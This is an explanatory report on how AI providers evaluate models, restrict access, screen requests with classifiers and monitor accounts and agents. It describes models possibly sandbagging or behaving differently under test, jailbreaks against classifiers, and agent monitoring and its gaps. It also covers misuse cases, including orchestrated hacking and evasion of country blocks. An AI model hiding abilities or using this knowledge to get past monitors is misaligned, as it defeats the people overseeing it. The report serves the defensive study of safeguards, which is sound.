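Models may also notice that they are in a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limits of its assessment, and Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* explains that a model might hide an ability to get deployed or face less monitoring. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, which is the opposite of the common worry that models behave better in tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models. They were less reliable for predicting how often a given model would misbehave.

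Outside evaluators can think of attacks that a company's own staff overlook. But they depend on the company for access and may have conflicts of interest, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that results become less accurate as testers move from a single model to a system of several agents. The newest products are increasingly multi-agent systems.

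### Four ways to control access

Because tests can't show that a model is safe with everyone, providers also limit who can use it and how much.

Application approval was the strictest control that providers applied to ordinary customers around 2022. A developer described a planned product and waited for the provider's permission to launch it. This stops products with an openly forbidden purpose and lets the provider suggest safeguards before anyone gets hurt. Honest developers have to wait, which is hardest on small firms that can't earn anything until they launch. The control fails when an applicant lies or changes the product after approval. For example, a fraudster could describe a maths tutor and then use the access to write phishing emails. Reviewing every application also takes more staff as the number of customers grows, and OpenAI stopped doing it in late 2022.

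Rate limits cap how many requests an account can send in a given time. They slow down anything that needs volume, such as spam or copying a model by training another one on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes only one case involving the company's strongest class of models, and it was an attempt at such copying. Rate limits also burden honest customers with uneven demand. If thirty pupils open the maths tutor at the start of a lesson, the firm may hit its limit, even though the rest of its allowance goes unused overnight. Attackers can spread their requests over many accounts, and a limit doesn't stop someone who needs a single answer about a toxin.

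Identity checks tie an account to a real person or organisation. A provider may ask for a phone number, a payment card or an official document, and may block whole countries. These checks make it harder for a banned user to return and give investigators somebody to look for. They also reduce users' privacy and exclude people who lack the required documents or live in a blocked country.

Determined users get around country blocks. Anthropic blocks China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries, but *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* (Tom's Hardware) describes researchers who reached Claude from a blocked country through another company's platform. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and bought access from unofficial resellers. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the same people tried to return through services that keep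 no data.

Even knowing who someone is doesn't reveal what they intend. The same researchers wanted help with a grant application for work to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more dangerous. The application seemed to come from civilian scientists, but Anthropic found signs that the work would take place at a military facility. The company admits that it can't always tell weapons work from vaccine research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, and it blocked the activity without waiting to be certain. Its newer models have tighter rules on a wider range of biology questions, so honest biologists also lose some help.

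Vetted access is meant to restore that help to people the provider trusts. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, then to paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days. Ordinary users can have it review code for security flaws but not write exploits. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Anthropic similarly gave its Mythos models first to a few selected organisations. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) points out that the small scale let Anthropic see how people used them.

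Vetting stops the casual attacker while letting defenders look for flaws in their own systems first. Its main drawback is that large, well-known organisations pass more easily than a freelance security researcher or a six-person firm. Outside testers can also be denied access. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that nobody could independently evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it publicly. Safeguards on Fable 5, the related public model, redirected roughly 8% of the tasks in one general benchmark to an older model. API customers got a refusal instead, unless they had set up the older model as a fallback.

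Restricting access to trusted organisations fails if one of them has a dishonest employee or loses a password. It also becomes less useful as open-weight models catch up, though a few months may still be enough for defenders to fix the worst flaws.

### The US government's role

In 2026, the US government began to influence who could use the strongest models. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Early access could let officials find a dangerous ability before the model is released, though it may also make honest customers wait weeks longer to use it.

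On June 12 the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls, the rules on which technologies may go abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) describes this as "Washington pulling the plug on Fable and Mythos". The models returned on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6.

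Lawfare's article calls the result a licensing system in practice. That seems fair, because a developer that has seen the government force a competitor's models off the market has good reason to treat a voluntary review as compulsory. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't check what officials test for or which results would lead them to object.

A business that had built its product on Fable 5 would have needed another model for 19 days. The order could work only because Anthropic had not released the models' weights.

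### What a small deployer inherits

The tutoring firm doesn't have to repeat all of this work. How much it has to repeat depends on whether it uses an API or runs downloaded weights.

| Step | Through a provider's API | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | The provider does them | The developer's results, if any, cover only the original version |
| Training to refuse | Inherited, but the firm's additions may weaken it | Inherited, but retraining may weaken it |
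| Account of weaknesses | The provider's system card | Whatever the developer published |
| Rate limits and identity checks | The provider applies them to the firm, and the firm to its pupils | The firm does everything |
| Tests of the finished tutor | The firm does them | The firm does them |

The firm has to test the finished tutor because a product can be less safe than the model inside it. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared scientific agents with the language models they were built on, using three runs of 50 requests for the single-message tests. Some agents refused less often than the underlying model, and in several cases where attacks succeeded much more often, refusals also fell. Safety got worse in some agents that did better on a hard science test and in some that did worse. The firm therefore can't treat improvement at maths as evidence that its tutor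 is still safe.

To choose a model, the firm could start with a published comparison, such as the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up against common attacks. Models score higher for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. But a general index can't measure how a model behaves as a tutor when a twelve-year-old spends an hour trying to make it swear.

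The firm needs its own test for that. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers applying for grants, also works as a checklist for a small deployer. It recommends defining a pass and a fail precisely, including both mild and severe cases, and testing the product in the form people use. Anthropic suggests at least 100 different cases for long conversations, or 1,000 for simpler single-message tests. It also advises using a different model as the grader and comparing its grades with human experts' grades.

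Software can do part of this work. Martin (2026), in *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude*, describes a command that builds a test inside a developer's own project. With that help, six people could probably manage to write a hundred realistic conversations. Deciding what the tutor should say to a child who mentions self-harm is harder, and Anthropic recommends involving clinical experts, whom the firm would have to find and pay.

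## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Tests before release can show how often a model fails. To stop particular failures once people are using the model, providers run a safety classifier, a second and usually much smaller model that checks requests and answers against a policy.

### One request through a screened system

Suppose a pupil asks the maths tutor to write an email that looks as if it came from the school office and asks parents for their bank details. An input classifier first scores the request from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). If the score is 0.6 and the firm's threshold is 0.8, the request goes to the model, which either declines or starts writing. An output classifier then scores the answer at 0.95.

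The firm has to decide in advance what the system does when either score crosses the threshold. The system can block the answer and show a refusal. It can replace the answer with a safer one, perhaps on how to recognise a fake email. It can also pass the exchange to a slower and more thorough classifier, or to a person. If neither score crosses the threshold, the pupil gets the model's answer unchanged.

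Answers are awkward to check because chat products display text while the model is still writing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's approach, an output classifier that predicts after every token (a word or part of a word) whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as the prediction crosses the threshold, but it can't take back what the user has already read. The protection also depends on the software around the classifier. During testing, a bug let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

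Screening both requests and answers works better than screening only one. Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled a tenth of the queries that testers had used to attack an early version of the system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because many of the queries no longer asked for anything very harmful. Safety training reduced this only to about 14%. An input classifier brought it down to 2%, and adding an output classifier brought it to 0.5%.

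Published test results often leave out the classifiers. For example, the jailbreak scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are for the model without the classifiers that OpenAI uses in its products. This is sensible for finding weaknesses in the model, but customers can't tell from the scores how often the whole system fails.

### Learning a policy or reading it

Most classifiers learn a fixed policy from examples. People label thousands of requests as safe or unsafe under the policy, and the classifier learns to give the same labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier is never given the policy itself, so it has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common.

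Each time it runs, a policy-reading classifier reads both the written policy and the content to judge, reasons about how the policy applies, and then gives a verdict. This makes rules much easier to change. When Anthropic lifted its broad ban on personalised campaign messages, a deployer that followed Anthropic's rules could have edited one paragraph of its policy and rerun its tests. With a fixed-policy classifier, it would have had to relabel its campaign examples and retrain.

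The price is speed and computing power, because the classifier has to write out its reasoning before it can answer. *RealGuard* (2026) compares a classifier that does this, taking 792 milliseconds per check, with one that reasons in its internal numerical states and takes 57. The faster one was also slightly more accurate on requests, with an F1 score of 82.8 against 81.0. (F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses harmful items or flags harmless ones.)

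Written reasoning may not improve accuracy when the policy is fixed. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same model on the same 127,465 examples in two ways, once to reason before its verdict and once to give only the verdict. The F1 scores were 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. A verdict-only model a third of the size scored 82.90 and used about a hundredth of the computing power of a reasoning classifier. When Na generated fresh reasoning for the same inputs, the verdict changed for only about 5% of them, so the reasoning mostly justified a decision the model had already reached.

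The difference was larger under a strict threshold. With both set to flag 1% of harmless items, Na's small classifier caught 44.8% of the harmful items and the reasoning classifier caught 10.1%. The reasoning classifier's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to separate the worst cases from the merely suspicious ones.

These results don't count against policy-reading classifiers in general, because both of Na's designs had learned a fixed idea of harm. Na expects reasoning to help when a policy has several steps or combines several conditions, as OpenAI's rule on "scaled" campaign messages does. *LPG* (2026) gives some evidence for this. Classifiers that read a policy but don't reason about it are fast, but their accuracy changed by up to 7.4 percentage points when the researchers reordered the rules, which makes them hard for a deployer to rely on.

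Developers are trying to get the benefits of reasoning with less computation. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a classifier with about four billion parameters that reads its policy at run time and reasons only when a case needs it. It scored 88.2 on a test with changing policies, while a much larger general-purpose model scored 88.8.

| | Fixed policy learned from examples | Written policy read each time |
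|---|---|---|
| Speed | One quick pass through a small model | Often much slower, because the model writes out its reasoning |
| Cost | About a hundredth of a reasoning classifier's computing power in Na's test | High if it checks everything |
| Accuracy | Often better with tens of thousands of good labels | Often better for new or subtle rules with few examples |
| Changing a rule | Relabel examples and retrain | Edit the policy and test again |
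| Explanation | A score | Reasoning that a reviewer can read, though it may not be the real cause of the verdict |

### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

OpenAI uses both designs together. Its policy-reading classifier is an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding the model for matching human experts' judgements. (OpenAI has also released a downloadable version, gpt-oss-safeguard.)

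For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers set to miss as little relevant material as possible, so they also flag a lot of harmless material, such as homework about cells. Safety Reasoner then checks the flagged material against a detailed list of categories, and the result determines how the system responds. For images and Sora 2 videos, Safety Reasoner checks the output step by step during generation and can block it in real time.

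OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user gets an answer without delay. If the check finds something unsafe, OpenAI can still intervene, but the user may already have read part of the answer. Checking in the background therefore makes more sense when the risk is an insult than when it is instructions that could help somebody hurt other people.

Safety Reasoner also affects how OpenAI launches models. The company often starts with strict policies and a lot of checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the model. In some launches around 2025, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power, so a provider may be willing to devote that much when a new model's risks are uncertain. A similar share would noticeably increase the tutoring firm's hosting bill.

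Even with the extra computing power, accuracy is far from perfect. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives Safety Reasoner's F1 scores on two public test sets as 82.8 and 81.3. GPT-5 Thinking, a general reasoning model, scored 79.8 and 81.0 on the same sets.

*ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards* is an outside review of the protections on ChatGPT Agent, one of the products that Safety Reasoner helps to screen. OpenAI reported that its monitor caught 84% of one test set, and that the model's training prevented bad answers to 88% and 97% of the inputs in two others. Multiplying the failure rates could understate how many requests get past both layers, because the figures come from different test sets and requests that get past the model's training may also get past the monitor. The main doubt in the review concerns users who keep trying until something works.

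### Why rare harm is hard to screen for

Three numbers describe how well a classifier works. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful requests that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful.

A hypothetical provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, which seem very good. It flags 95 of the harmful requests and about 100,000 of the harmless ones. Only 95 of the roughly 100,100 flagged requests are therefore harmful, a precision of less than 0.1%. If the provider blocked every flagged request, it would turn away more than a thousand harmless requests for every harmful one.

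A second stage makes the list of flagged requests usable. Suppose a slower classifier examines only those requests and keeps 90% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 | – |
| Flagged by the first stage | 95 | About 100,000 | About 0.1% |
| Still flagged after the second stage | About 86 | About 500 | About 15% |

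The provider now has fewer than 600 cases a day, which a team of people could review. About one in seven is harmful. The second stage sees only 1% of the traffic, so even if it costs 50 times as much per request as the first stage, it raises the total cost by only half. But each stage misses some harmful requests, so the overall detection rate falls from 95% to about 86%.

The example assumes that the provider knows these rates, that they hold for real traffic, and that every request is clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Reasonable reviewers may disagree, though, about whether a villain's speech in a pupil's short story is harmful. The second stage's rates also have to be measured on requests that the first stage has flagged. These are harder to classify than ordinary requests, so a false positive rate of 0.5% measured on everyday chat would be too optimistic.

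Precision also depends on how common harmful requests are. If 10,000 of the 10 million requests were harmful, the same first-stage classifier would have a precision of nearly 9%. Precision measured on a test set that is half harmful is therefore a very poor guide to precision in a product where harmful requests are rare.

Finally, the example treats the 100 harmful requests as separate events, but small chances of failure add up over repeated attempts, as they do over a long conversation. If each attempt independently had a 14.5% chance of getting past both stages, somebody who tried five versions of a request would have a 54% chance of getting at least one through.

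Moving the threshold changes which mistakes the provider makes. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 score emails for phishing and spam and measured its errors at different thresholds. The table applies their error rates to the 10 million requests. Screening emails differs from screening chatbot requests, so the table shows only the general pattern of the trade-off.

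| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 72.9% | 0.2% | About 27 | 20,000 |
| Medium | 87.5% | 0.8% | About 13 | 80,000 |
| Low | 97.0% | 6.0% | 3 | 600,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium adds about 4,000 false alarms for each additional harmful request caught, and lowering it from medium to low adds about 55,000. Whether that many false alarms are acceptable depends on the harm. Few people would accept them to stop some spam, but many might to avoid helping somebody make a biological weapon, especially if a flagged request got a second check instead of an immediate refusal.

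### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic built its constitutional classifiers to screen requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The constitution is a list, in ordinary language, of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The permitted kinds include explanations of high-school chemistry, and the restricted kinds include ways to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers for each category, which are then translated and rephrased to add variety. Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples.

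This is a compromise between the two designs. People can read and edit the policy as text, but the classifier learns it in advance and screens each request without being given the text. If Anthropic changes a rule, it must generate new examples and retrain the classifier, but nobody has to label thousands of conversations by hand.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system. For the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most of the harmful questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours. The target was to get answers to ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained a jailbreak that met this target for all ten questions.

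However, the prototype was far too strict for a real product, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Refusing that often would in itself stop many attacks.

For the improved version, Sharma and colleagues used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. They chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives below fixed limits. They then ran automated attacks about chemical weapons, including kinds that weren't in the classifiers' training data. The protected model blocked more than 95% of the attacks, and the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. The refusal rate on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

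The evidence is good, but it comes from two different systems. Hundreds of people attacked the prototype that refused too much, while the version that was practical to use faced only automated attacks. The rise in refusals is also a rough estimate, since 0.38% of the 5,000 sampled conversations is just 19. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would have had a worse experience than the average user.

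Anthropic deployed classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic aimed to block long, detailed help with a weapon, not every isolated textbook fact. It called false positives inevitable and exempted vetted organisations from some of the blocking. Slower checks also ran after answers had been sent. These could be more accurate because no user was waiting, but they ran too late to block an answer.

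*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which makes three main changes. First, one classifier judges each answer together with the request that led to it, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context. Second, a first stage that uses little compute checks everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag leads to another check rather than a refusal.

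The third change was to use a linear probe for the first stage. A language model produces large sets of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harm. Since the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open-weight model would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system averages the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one alarming word doesn't stop a harmless answer.

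Only somebody with access to a model's activations can use a probe. The tutoring firm could in principle add a probe to a model it runs itself, but not to one it reaches through an API.

In the final system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combined the probe's score with a separate classifier's score. Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier ones. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

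| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing power is the clearest result. Anthropic says the final system uses roughly 1% of the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the first version.

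Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is only about a third when measured against the previous-generation system in the table. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two-stage system without a probe. Its 0.05% rate is still low, and would mean 5,000 refusals on 10 million requests a day, compared with 4.4 million at the prototype's 44%.

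The evidence on robustness is promising but thin. Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found between three and four. If attempts were independent, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance in a system no better than the previous generation. The difference between the final system and the two-stage system could easily be chance. Cunningham and colleagues also tested probes on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, and combining a probe with a separate classifier stopped more of them than either did alone. That supports the design, although a test on recorded attacks doesn't measure how well it holds up when attackers adapt to a live system.

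Determined testers still get past these classifiers. Bounty hunters found one universal jailbreak against the first generation, and experts outside the bounty programme later defeated the two-stage version with substantial effort.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Deployers usually choose a threshold by trying several on a test set and keeping the one that looks best. That threshold may do worse on new traffic. For example, Bista and colleagues picked a threshold for Claude Sonnet 4's email scores this way, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%, but the rate on new emails was 4%.

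They then used conformal calibration, in which the deployer collects, say, 2,000 harmless examples that the classifier hasn't seen and records their scores. When a new email arrives, the deployer counts how many of those scores are at least as high as the email's, adds one, and divides by 2,001 to get a p-value. The deployer flags the email if the p-value is 0.01 or less, which happens when at most 19 of the harmless examples scored at least as high.

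The guarantee holds because a harmless new email from the same source as the examples is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of 2,001. Its chance of landing in the top 20 is therefore 20 in 2,001, just under 1%. Ties can only lower that chance. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is inaccurate.

With this method, Claude's false positive rate fell to 0.8%, within the target, but its detection rate also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's detection rate fell much further, from 88.7% to 56.4%. It gave only ten different scores, which left no suitable place for the threshold. Averaging three runs with some randomness produced finer scores and a detection rate of 73.2%, but took three times the work. Bista and colleagues advise rejecting a classifier if it can meet the target only by missing too much.

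A deployer can set a different action for each range of p-values. Bista and colleagues propose passing emails above 0.10 automatically, sending those between 0.01 and 0.10 to an analyst and those between 0.005 and 0.01 to a specialist, and blocking the rest, with staff able to reverse a block. The guarantee then limits how many harmless emails reach each level or a stricter one.

Guaranteeing a very low false positive rate takes a lot of data. With 2,000 examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 2,001, or about 0.05%. The two-stage system in the worked example wrongly flags only 0.005% of harmless requests. To guarantee that rate, a provider would need at least 19,999 harmless examples. A large provider can collect that many easily, but a new firm with few users may have to wait until it has enough.

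Other methods instead limit how much harmful content a classifier misses. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, studied general-purpose models instructed to act as classifiers. Their method writes many versions of the instructions and tests them on set-aside attacks. It keeps only the versions whose rate of missed attacks is, with high confidence, below a chosen limit, then picks the one that lets the most harmless requests through.

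In their results, stricter limits on missed attacks meant blocking more harmless requests. On one set of attacks hidden in documents, the instructions for GPT-4o mini let through 58% of harmless requests when the limit on missed attacks was 10%, and 86% when it was 30%. The simpler of the two procedures they tested found no acceptable instructions for some combinations of model and limit.

Similar guarantees can cover actions as well as text. *CORA* (2026) applies one to agents that operate phone apps. To keep the rate of harmful actions at or below 1%, a developer with 999 test cases would choose a threshold that lets through at most nine harmful actions, because the method adds one to the count and divides by 1,000. The limit holds on average across possible test sets, so a developer with an unlucky set could still choose a threshold that lets through more than 1%. *Online Safety Monitoring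 for LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter alternative that keeps the rate within the limit for all but a small, chosen share of possible test sets. It blocks more and usually needs more data, which may be worthwhile when a single failure would do serious harm.

All of these guarantees depend on future traffic resembling the test cases. When Bista and colleagues calibrated one classifier on one collection of emails and used it on another, its false positive rate was 2.1%, more than twice the target. Exam season or a new group of younger pupils could have the same effect for the tutoring firm. The firm would also have to recalibrate after any change to the classifier or its instructions.

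Attackers are a more serious problem for limits on missed harm, because they deliberately send requests unlike the ones in the test set. Jawad and colleagues exclude adaptive attackers from their guarantee for this reason. A limit on false positives is more reliable, since disguising a harmful request doesn't change how the classifier treats other users' harmless requests. But that limit doesn't guarantee how many attacks the classifier will catch.

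An overall limit can also hide unfair treatment. Suppose that 5% of the tutor's pupils write in a second language and the classifier wrongly blocks 10% of their harmless questions, compared with 0.5% for everyone else. The overall false positive rate is just under 1%, so the firm meets its target even though those pupils are 20 times as likely as the others to have a harmless question blocked.

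## Monitoring accounts over time and responding to misuse

Even with well-set thresholds, a classifier evaluates only one exchange, or at most one conversation, at a time. People who run long operations seldom put the whole plan into one conversation.

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers that it calls GTG-10007. They probably lived in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates. They used Claude to target about fifty organisations in fields from energy to healthcare, as well as government agencies in several regions. They copied hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company, and took citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

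The group scouted foreign government networks, took security products apart to find flaws, wrote malware and collected intelligence, all in parallel. A lead AI agent split jobs into tasks and handed them to many subagents. The hackers saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions so they could resume a half-finished campaign in a new one.

One subagent might only have to list the machines on a network, which system administrators do every day, so anyone who saw that request alone could easily take it for maintenance. A month of the group's requests would also include stolen passwords, which are much harder to explain that way.

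In other cases, no exchange looks harmful. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, but Claude played more than 4,700 invented people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and according to Anthropic the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". The apps broke Anthropic's disclosure rule for public-facing chatbots, but a classifier given only the chats has no information about how the apps were advertised.

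### From a log to a case

A provider needs records to monitor accounts. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless it needs them for a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Automated systems assess the stored data by default. A provider also has account information, such as the email address, payment method and the network addresses used to access the account.

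Investigators can learn things from a month of records that they couldn't learn from a single exchange. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have served harmful ends. The search depended on knowing who was asking as well as what they asked.

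The next step is to link accounts that belong together. One account, which somebody used to write a grant application on poxviruses, had a randomly generated email address, but its operator logged in through the same proxies (computers that relay traffic and hide where it comes from) as a group of banned accounts. The account turned out to belong to a reseller, and more than a dozen unrelated customers were using it.

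Investigators can also compare wording and web hosting. Several propaganda operations reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. In another case, about 70 seemingly independent news sites shared hosting, which led Anthropic to a single operator account and a French advertising agency.

Each of these links is weak evidence by itself. Thirty pupils in a classroom may share one network address, and thousands of honest developers copy the same prompt from a tutorial. A provider that links accounts too readily could ban a whole school because of one pupil, so it needs several kinds of evidence that agree.

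Providers then have to decide which alerts to examine first. Neilon (2024), in *From Crisis to Control*, presents a framework by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It recommends choosing the triggers for an investigation in advance, such as unusual use or a report from outside, and ranking incidents by urgency and potential impact. (Neilon, like Cottier, worked at Rethink Priorities.)

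An attacker's technical skill is no longer a good guide to how much damage they can do. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration now separates high-risk from low-risk actors. A student who can coordinate twenty AI agents may do more damage than an expert who works alone. The AI's degree of autonomy isn't a reliable measure of harm either, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins in the September report.

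Human investigators take over the cases that seem most important. For example, Anthropic's biology classifier had already blocked the grant application on chikungunya virus, but investigators continued to examine the case and found that the platform behind it served dozens of life scientists.

Companies sometimes learn of misuse from outsiders. Anthropic learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. The operation was already supplying a local radio station with material every day. Anthropic then used what it learned about the operator's behaviour to build automated detection that could find similar operations without a tip.

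### Choosing a response

Neilon lists responses that range from blocking particular users to withdrawing the model. A provider can also limit how often people use the model, switch off a feature or temporarily forbid a kind of use. A warning may be enough for a campaign worker who didn't know the rule on tailored emails, but a provider should immediately block hackers copying a hospital's records.

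A provider can ask for proof of identity as a step between a warning and a ban, so that honest customers can clear themselves. Anthropic may do this when it finds signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from a blocked country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

Banning one account achieves little if its owner has thousands, so Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a network of accounts and then act against all of them. But the misuse may continue while investigators gather evidence, and even a thorough ban may not last, since one banned operator returned within days.

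Stolen API keys make the choice harder. An API key is a code that, like a password, identifies a customer's program to the provider. One French-speaking activist hacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys, switching between keys so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. Banning those accounts would have punished the keys' owners. A provider has to cancel the stolen key and warn its owner, whose product may stop working until the owner installs a new one. The tutoring firm's key could be stolen too if the firm left it in its app's code, and the firm might not notice until the bill arrived.

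Providers also report some cases to the authorities. US law requires them to report apparent child sexual abuse material, but they use their own judgement for most other misuse. When Anthropic found data thieves linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters, it banned the accounts and contacted government authorities, companies in the industry and victims. Although banning the accounts couldn't recover data the thieves had already copied, warning victims could help them fix the vulnerability.

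Neilon notes that few of these responses work for models with public weights. But the tutoring firm could still suspend a pupil from using a model that it runs itself.

### Monitoring the models themselves

In 2024, Neilon criticised OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for having no clear, detailed plans for incidents after deployment. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI published a much more specific procedure, but it covers the company's own training runs and tests, where the suspect is an AI agent rather than a customer.

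OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in several stages. Classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity at every token, much like the probes in Anthropic's newest classifiers. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power. The investigators examine the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

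OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags activity. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If everyone meets both targets, an agent could therefore keep going for about an hour after the system first detects something. An hour is short compared with investigations that take weeks, but agents also work fast. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, attackers using AI went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The hour is also counted only from detection, so the targets give no protection against activity the system misses.

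The pause rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. This is sensible for a training run, since a mistaken pause wastes some of OpenAI's time and money. It would be much harsher on paying customers. A hospital, for example, could lose access to its software because nobody at the provider cleared an alert within half an hour.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though this varies widely between tasks. Anthropic's latest classifiers add far less, but they don't examine everything an agent has done.

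Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, which left some runs that used tools unmonitored. For models at least as capable as its Sol models, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests that involve tools. On August 7, after deciding that the unreleased Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the rule to all use of Astra with tools.

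Even a classifier that scores well in tests can't catch misuse in chats it doesn't screen, and Anthropic has also had gaps in coverage. Its classifiers for biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report.

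METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the same Risk Report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

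Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the conclusions stayed the same. The veto is a good reason to be wary of any praise in the review, but a weaker reason to doubt criticism that the company allowed to appear.

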